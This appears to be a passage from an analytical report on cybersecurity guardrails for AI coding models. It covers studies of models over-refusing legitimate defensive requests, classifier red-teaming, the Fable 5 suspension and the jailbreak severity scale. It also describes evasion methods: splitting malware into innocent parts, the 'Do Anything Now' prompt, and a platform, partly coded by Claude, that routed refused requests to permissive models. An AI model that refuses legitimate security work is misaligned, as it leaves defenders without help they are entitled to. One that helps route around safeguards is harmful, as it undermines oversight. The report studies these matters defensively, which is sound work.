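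Researchers have looked more closely at models refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defend computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, and models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. A model designed with an emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, a leading general model 10.2% and an open-weight model 6.6%.

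Vocabulary again made the biggest difference. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for requests that meant the same thing without them. The effect remained when the user explicitly said that the work was authorised.

In RMCBench, models more often refused malicious requests that used openly malicious words, while in this test they more often refused innocent requests that used security words. Defenders have no reason to avoid the ordinary terms of their profession, but attackers do. A model that reacts to wording is therefore more likely to refuse defenders and help attackers. The two tests used different models, and newer ones may not react this way, although the 2026 figures suggest that at least some still do.

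In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether to refuse a request by judging its technical content. They say policies that ban broad subjects or depend on users' stated intentions give inconsistent answers and fail when someone disguises a request or splits it into parts. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra.

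They propose five questions instead: how much the model's response would contribute to an attack, how much damage that attack could do, how technically demanding the help is, how useful it is to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A developer could decide how to weigh the answers. For example, a common task that helps defenders a great deal might be allowed even though it has some use in an attack.

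Linder and colleagues say the method resolves inconsistencies in how current leading models behave. It would at least stop a criminal from gaining anything by inventing a contract, but the hospital's tester would gain nothing by mentioning her real one either, so testers like her would still need verified access.

### Tests of the whole guarded system

When classifiers are added around a model, a fixed list of requests is no longer a good test. The developer can train the classifiers until they catch everything on the list, but a real attacker will change approach after each failure. Testers of whole systems therefore do the same, using each response to plan the next attempt, often with a reward for success. A useful report of such a test includes the time they spent, what counted as success, what they found and how many harmless requests the system blocked.

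The best-known studies of this kind come from Anthropic and mostly concern chemical and biological weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the company's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model produced it.

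Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal bypass of an early version, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none, but this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A revised version had much smaller drawbacks, raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing needs by 23.7%. Of 10,000 automatically generated bypass attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal bypass.

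In 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because the earlier system could miss harmful content that looked innocent by itself. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic, and only suspicious conversations go to a second check that uses more. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and that testers found no universal bypass in over 1,700 hours.

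The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute compares the biological safeguards on two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal bypass of the safeguards on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. They had found such bypasses in every system they tested. The time needed is a useful measure for a guardrail that will eventually fail, because seven hours of expert work will deter many more people than ten minutes would.

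#### How far these results apply to code

Classifiers probably perform better in tests on chemical and biological questions than they would on code. Few people have an everyday reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, so a classifier can be very sensitive to the subject and still block few legitimate requests. Programmers routinely ask about passwords, network connections and security flaws, so an equally sensitive cyber classifier would block far more legitimate work. To avoid that, its developer has to let more borderline requests through.

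The criterion for a successful bypass may not carry over to malicious code either. Testers look for a method that works every time because making a chemical weapon requires answers to many connected questions. Someone who wants a password stealer may need only one working program, so a method that succeeds once in twenty attempts could be enough, even though it would fail the test for a universal bypass.

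*MobileCybench* (2026) was designed to measure how well agents find flaws in mobile apps, but the researchers also noted when a provider's safety block interrupted the work. They ran five combinations of model and agent software.

| Agent and model | Runs with a safety block | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24 of 96 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 42 of 99 | 42.4% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 0 of 86 | 0% |
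| OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 91 | 0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | 0 of 99 | 0% |

With Opus 4.8, the system blocked 21 of 52 runs in which the agent had to attack through a malicious app on the same phone, but only 3 of 44 in which it attacked remotely. Writing a malicious app plainly looks more like making malware, so the classifier was responding to a real difference between the tasks, even though all the runs were part of a research project.

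A block didn't always end the attempt. Of the 42 Opus 5 runs that were blocked, 31 ended at the block, and in 7 the agent still triggered the flaw.

The zeros for the other models are hard to interpret. They could mean that OpenAI's safeguards allow more of this kind of work or respond to different signs, such as activity across an account. GLM-5.2 has open weights, so whoever hosts it decides whether to add a filter. The rates cover only runs with a surviving transcript. The tasks also aren't labeled to show which requests a guardrail should stop, so *MobileCybench* can show how often the systems stepped in but not how often they were right.

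Filters outside the model can also interfere with safety research. One of the five judges in *Code as a Weapon* was an open-weight model from OpenAI that ran on another company's servers. The researchers used it only to classify each request as calling for code or for knowledge. For 123 of the 6,675 requests, the hosting company's filter returned an error on every attempt. Of those, 115 came from AdvBench, where the filter blocked 22.1% of the requests. The harmful text quoted in the prompts evidently triggered the filter, even though the researchers' question about it was harmless.

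On a private computer, the same model would have had only its refusal training, which may not be enough by itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, discusses the assessment and reports that a model, apparently Kimi K3, attempted offensive operations despite its safeguards. The paper gives no rate, so it doesn't show how often Kimi K3 refused.

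### When testers find no bypass

If a company reports thousands of hours of testing without a universal bypass, we can estimate roughly how high the rate of finding one could be. Suppose testers find universal bypasses at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then *e*^(−*rT*), which falls below 5% once *rT* exceeds about 3. So if testers find none in 3,000 hours, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one per thousand hours.

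That result is respectable for a product with a few hundred determined attackers, but less reassuring for one with many millions of users. If people spend a total of 100,000 hours trying to get past the same system, a rate just under the limit would still produce nearly a hundred bypasses, and others could use any bypass that was published.

The calculation also assumes that later attackers resemble the testers. Some will be more skilled, will use newer AI models to search for weaknesses, or will have months instead of weeks. They can also read about methods that nobody knew during the test. However, ordinary attackers risk losing their accounts, while invited testers usually have permission to continue after hundreds of suspicious requests. A test without account bans could therefore make a product look weaker than it is.

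A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so it may not hold after a developer loosens a classifier to please customers. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers withstood their test but refused too many requests. A later system refused fewer, and members of the public got past it within a week. The two groups of testers differed, so the lower refusal rate may not be the reason.

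A search for a universal bypass misses most of the ways a coding model might help an attacker. Testers who find no such bypass haven't shown that the system stops every harmful program, and they haven't tested the requests that the rules allow. For example, if a thief asks for a backup tool's upload function and the classifier allows it, the guardrail has worked as designed, so the testers wouldn't report a failure.

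## What happens after a bypass is reported

A bypass may get a user anything from a slightly more helpful answer to a working attack program. Anthropic sorts bypasses into three kinds by how much they unlock.

A *minor bypass* gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the safety margin, so it is probably harmless. For example, a user might get Fable 5 to list a company's public web servers after it first refused. A *narrow harmful bypass* unlocks one kind of harmful help. It might produce password stealers, for example, but no other malware. A *universal bypass* unlocks a whole class of harmful help, so an attacker could use one method to write a password stealer, spread it and hide it from antivirus software.

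Anthropic rates most narrow harmful bypasses as low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do with them. The boundaries between the three kinds of bypass are blurry. A minor bypass sometimes gets a model to answer requests that could be either harmful or defensive, and testers disagree about how much a method must unlock to count as universal. In Anthropic's first test of its constitutional classifiers, a universal method had to get answers to all ten questions. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI counts a method as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity.

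### The usual cycle

When a researcher reports a method that gets a coding model to write malware, the developer's staff first try to reproduce the result. This may take several attempts because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They check whether the program works and whether other models would write it without a bypass. They may also search stored conversations for signs that someone else has used the method. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives research on bypasses as one reason for keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days.

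The staff then judge how severe the bypass is, which determines how fast they respond. For the worst cases, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start putting temporary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Developers often patch a bypass by retraining a classifier, which they can replace without changing the model. They then retest the system with the reported prompts. Careful developers also test variations on those prompts. They test a large set of harmless requests too, because the retrained classifier may also block harmless work that resembles the bypass.

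A patch that stops a bypass can also block many more harmless requests. Suppose a patch raises the share of bypass attempts the classifier blocks from 2% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless coding requests it blocks from 1% to 3%. If programmers send a million harmless requests a day, the patch wrongly blocks 20,000 more of them daily, while only a handful of people may ever have tried the bypass. The developer will then want to make the classifier less sensitive again, and has to check that this doesn't bring the bypass back.

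### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours on its guardrails without finding a universal bypass. On Thursday night, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers had got past those guardrails. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

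Anthropic describes the technique only in outline. The researchers essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model identified several vulnerabilities. It also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified national security threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, the rules that limit which technology foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable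 way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

#### The government and Amazon

Anthropic said the order didn't explain the government's concern in detail. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the level set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

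Amazon has said almost nothing about the bypass. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), a spokesman said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions, but he didn't confirm that Amazon had tested Anthropic's models. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials shortly after the researchers found the bypass. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined its work on a way to rate bypasses.

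#### Anthropic and outside experts

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new leading models. It wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence as of the day of the order.

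Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and in her view a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves.

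Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The number of signatures adds less support than it seems to, because Moussouris, who also signed, says the other signatories hadn't read the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had, and Anthropic had chosen her. Her account is detailed and she has long experience with export rules, but it would be easier to rely on if another independent expert also read the report.

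Senator Mark Warner took a middle position, telling CyberScoop that export restrictions on leading models may sometimes be warranted but need a transparent process with consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Christopher Padilla, a Commerce official under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the episode.

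Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the treatment of Fable 5 had frightened OpenAI, which chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models.

### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". The figure applies only to that technique, not to all bypasses or harmful requests.

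Some accounts make the result sound stronger than Anthropic did. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many failures as 99%. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, independently verified the result. Anthropic makes a vaguer claim, that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That praise also covers the old guardrails, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it can't confirm the patch's success rate.

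Someone who keeps trying could still occasionally get past the new classifier. But Anthropic says that in the few cases where the model provides information, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

#### What weaker models could do

Anthropic also tested whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic therefore considers the bypass minor. Techzine agrees, but admits it knows little about the specifics.

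If these tests are right, the patch may have achieved little against attackers. The new classifier sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8's own guardrails may stop some of these requests, but an attacker who gets an answer still has the help that the bypass provided.

Calling the bypass minor also conflicts somewhat with the categories Anthropic published in early July. They classify writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block regardless of what other models can do. One of the outputs in Amazon's report was exploit code. Anthropic can reasonably call that output harmless in context, but only by considering what it added to existing tools, since its category alone would make it seem more serious.

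The comparison with weaker models has another limit. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers tried the technique on flaws they already knew about. Weaker models could match Fable 5 on those flaws and still fall far behind it on harder ones. The tests show that the reported output wasn't special, but not what the technique would have produced on code with unknown, difficult flaws. A government worried about Mythos-level abilities would want that tested. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such abilities, and no published account describes evidence that it did.

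#### The cost to defenders

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that this is defenders' daily work. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that most need help are left with the weaker fallback. She wants developers to remove only the guardrails most likely to interrupt defenders and drive up computing costs.

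She gives no count of the extra blocks, and Anthropic's post doesn't include one either, so how much less useful the model became to honest programmers is unknown. No one disputes that it became somewhat less useful to them. Anthropic made the change in response to a bypass that exposed nothing new, to satisfy a government that had switched the model off.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to discuss how bad a bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had developed with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

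Reviewers score a bypass on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a security expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones.
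- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill a person needs to get from the technique to a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in security.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

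Reviewers add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include the lack of a quick fix and the danger of combining the bypass with others that remain open. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's published examples for both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. A common tutorial example of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, would be CJS-0.

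#### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a bypass's score for capability gain can depend on the date. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would score above zero, because Anthropic assumes that nothing else could find it then.

The reviewers would then score the other axes. If the technique worked on Log4Shell but on no other flaw, its breadth score would be 0. Its ease score would be high if a single prompt was enough, and its discoverability score would depend on whether the method was public or still confidential. If the total was modest, the reviewers could still raise the level. Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

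Today the same output adds nothing to what security scanners already find, so the scoring stops at capability gain. The bypass is CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first attempt.

The scale therefore measures how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do at a given time, not how badly the guardrail failed. A method that uncovers only old flaws today might uncover new ones with a more capable model. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. Giving such a finding the lowest rating benefits the company whose product the government had just suspended, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

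### A later version and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity guardrails. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

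| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | A score of 0 ends the scoring | Scored 0 to 3; limits how low or high the final rating can be |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one flaw | 0 for a single action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of use | Higher when the user needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person has to steer it; 3 if a novice can use it to automate an attack |
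| Ease of discovery | Full score if the technique is public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum stresses that a bypass scored zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings. This clarification helps because readers could easily take "informational" to mean that no one needs to act.

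Resilient Cyber supports a common scale but warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS, the 0-to-10 system security teams have used to rate software flaws for nearly two decades. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach the affected system, yet many organisations use it to decide which flaws to fix first. The US government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that includes such factors.

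Anthropic's draft has a similar gap because none of the four axes covers what the model has access to. The same bypass is far more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's live systems than on a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The developer often can't know what access the model has, so each customer would have to adjust the rating, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

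The other main criticism is about who assigns the ratings. A developer that rates bypasses of its own models has a reason to rate them low, and Techzine sees Anthropic's proposals as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, to run the scale. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's rating project for AI flaws and admits the bias, but his point about independence would apply whichever body took over.

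### Does a patch cover more than the reported case?

At a minimum, a patch should block the prompts in the report. A better patch also blocks the same trick when it is reworded or used to request a different program. Blocking a new trick that no one has reported is much harder. A developer that retests only the original prompts can truthfully announce a 99% success rate without knowing how the patch handles anything else.

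One of the best-known public bypasses, "Do Anything Now", was a prompt meant to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. A 2023 paper by Shen and colleagues, named after that prompt, studied similar ones as they circulated online. Developers can train their models against prompts that are public, which may be why publicly known bypasses made GPT-4 refuse more often in RMCBench. But that training helps only until someone invents a new bypass.

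*Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples*, a 2024 paper, treats each observed bypass as a sample of a wider class. A language model writes many variations on the sample, and the developer trains a classifier on all of them so that it can learn what they have in common instead of memorising one prompt. But the language model can only vary bypasses that someone has already observed.

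Developers disagree about how practical quick fixes are. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. Recent tests partly support them. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found no universal bypass of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds across Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Developers can evidently defend against known techniques, even in new combinations, but one company's patch doesn't protect another company's model.

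Resistance to known techniques also doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. If the proof is correct, patching will never remove every bypass, but it can still be worthwhile, because those that remain might take an expert months to find and might unlock very little.

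The Fable 5 patch had a more basic difficulty, because the technique in Amazon's report was close to an ordinary request to repair code. A developer can block an odd disguise with little effect on honest users, who have no reason to write that way. A narrow patch for this technique would miss slightly different requests, and a broad one would stop programmers from repairing their software. More examples would help a classifier recognise such requests, but not identify which users meant harm.

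### What disclosure and bug bounties change

A developer can patch only the bypasses it knows about, so it depends on people being willing to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Both run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws, for bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part, and the developer grades their findings against criteria they can't see.

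Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, excluding bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal bypass, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in the subject, because one has had reports ignored and the other leads an organisation that developers hire for tests. Their complaints about the rules are easier to check than their complaints about how companies behave, because the writers quote the programmes' terms.

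Keeping a bypass secret makes sense before it is patched, when publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model, but is harder to justify afterwards. Under Anthropic's weapons bounty, researchers may not discuss even resolved bypasses outside the programme without consent. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Legal risk can also deter people, because searching for bypasses usually violates a developer's terms of use. Some researchers refuse to sign the agreements and instead post their findings on social media, where attackers can read them before the developer has responded.

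After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. These terms are much more open than those of the weapons programmes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure. But the programme pays nothing, which is a weakness by Anthropic's own earlier reasoning that researchers without a well-paid legitimate outlet may be tempted to sell bypasses on the black market.

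Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe a bypass in general terms after a patch or a fixed period. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each one took to respond. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but AI developers can choose not to take part.

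An independent clearinghouse would have made the events of June easier to judge. Amazon took its finding to the government, and the public still has to rely on Anthropic, unnamed officials and one outside reader to know what the report contained. A clearinghouse could have tested the technique on harder targets, compared the results with those of other models and published a severity rating without revealing the prompts.

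Researchers could often publish a bypass soon after reporting it if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because a patch there reaches every user at once. With an open-weight model, users may keep running old copies for years after a patch is released, and publishing the bypass would expose those copies no matter how long the researcher waited.

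## How users switch models, tools and accounts

If a coding model refuses a thief's request for a password stealer, he can disguise the request and try again, or take it to another model. Switching leaves the first model's guardrail intact, so its developer's records will show a harmful request that was correctly refused, even if the thief got the program elsewhere an hour later.

What he gains depends on what he changes.

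| What the user switches to | What they leave behind | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Everything the first developer controls | The second developer's guardrails |
| A less guarded model from the same developer | The stricter refusal training and classifiers | The guardrails on the other model, and the developer's review of the account |
| Another route to the same model, such as a product that another company built on the API | Filters and account rules specific to the first route | The model's own refusals, and any filters on the new route |
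| An open-weight model on their own computer | Classifiers, account reviews and bans | Refusal training, until someone retrains the model |
| A new account after a ban | The record of suspicious activity on the old account | Refusals, classifiers and checks on new accounts |
| Resold or stolen access | The link between the activity and their own identity | Refusals, and the classifiers that apply to the account's owner |

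Someone who wants a password stealer can get around a ban with a new account or a stolen login, but the model will usually be just as likely to refuse, unless the stolen account has verified access. Another model may answer the request, though perhaps less well.

### Reasons for using several models

People also use several models for reasons unrelated to guardrails. A programmer might plan a project with an expensive model, write the routine code with a cheap one and make the icons with an image generator.

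Criminals divide their work in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations that abused Claude, describes a China-based studio with more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote the messages for the fake profiles, a small model from another company suggested replies for paid workers, and an image-editing model made the pictures. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, so refusals were probably not why the studio used other models.

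People may also buy access through an intermediary because of where they live. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so someone there may use one even for help with a calendar app.

Even when a guardrail does drive a user away, the refusal may have been a mistake. A hospital's penetration tester and a criminal might both ask for an exploit, get a refusal and try another company's model. Their actions look identical, although only the tester's refusal was a false positive.

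Using several models doesn't prove evasion. An investigator needs to know that the user moved the task because a model refused it. A message explaining the move would be good evidence, as would software that automatically redirects refused requests. Few published cases include either kind of evidence.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the use of several models as a growing trend. The company had disrupted more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024, but it doesn't say how many of them used other companies' models.

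Three cases in OpenAI's report concern code. In one, a Russian-speaking malware author used several ChatGPT accounts. The models refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the author asked for components that could have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another, a group of Korean-language accounts worked on malware and on servers for controlling infected computers. Each account mostly kept to one technical task, which could reflect an ordinary division of labour or an effort to look less suspicious. OpenAI doesn't report that the users in either case used another model.

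In the third case, a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and improve malware, and also asked it how DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI model, could automate more of the work. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group went ahead with the automation or, if it did, which model it used. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had separately described hackers whose activity overlapped with this group's, and one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that someone had reportedly used to send phishing messages. This supports OpenAI's view of who the users were, but it isn't evidence that they switched models. The group also seems to have been interested in DeepSeek for automation rather than as a way around refusals.

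The report's stronger examples are influence operations, which spread political messages under false identities. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video generators. OpenAI disrupted another operation in 2024, and the people behind it appeared in a 2025 Anthropic report about Claude. They may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them, or they may have used both all along.

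OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case that shows what can happen after a refusal, though none of its case studies is about writing harmful code. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found a matching hashtag and memes online, but hardly anyone had looked at them.

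The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. The user's documents mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese open-weight model, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The documents also mentioned 300 human operators in a single province, who could have written the plan themselves.

### Users who changed models after a block

Anthropic's report contains better evidence, because its investigators could sometimes see both the block and the user's response.

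The clearest case involving code is that of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned public data about software flaws into hacking exercises and wanted to train its own model on the results of leading American models solving them. Its employees tried Fable first, but stopped because the cybersecurity guardrails spoiled the results. They then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other company's model solved the exercises, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

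Fable's guardrails worked as intended, but the work continued on two other models, one of them also made by Anthropic. A developer that puts its strictest guardrails on its newest model gives users a reason to go back to an older one. Users who switch back lose whatever the newer model does better, though Anthropic doesn't say how much that mattered to Zhipu. Anthropic's account is flattering to its newest product, and the company doesn't publish the messages behind it. But the account is less flattering to Opus 4.6, which makes it somewhat more credible.

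The most detailed case concerns biology, though the method of switching models isn't specific to that field. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help applying for a grant to fund research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Investigators found that the platform's developers had built their own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

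Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform so that biology requests went to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

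This is the reverse of Anthropic's fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model. The scientists didn't have to decide to switch, and some may not have known they had. Their motives may have differed. The developers saw them as customers who disliked being blocked, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. The same software could get one scientist past a mistaken block and give another an answer that Anthropic had good reason to withhold.

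In another biology case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous form of bird flu, all of them on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's least capable class. Anthropic believes its classifiers kept the work off its better models, and it estimates that the help the researcher got was mainly clerical. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but it shows how a guardrail can reduce the help someone gets without making them leave. The researcher moved from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.

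Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The guardrails may have kept attackers away. Fable 5 was also public for only about two of those nine months, so attackers had little time to try it, and older Claude models were available throughout.

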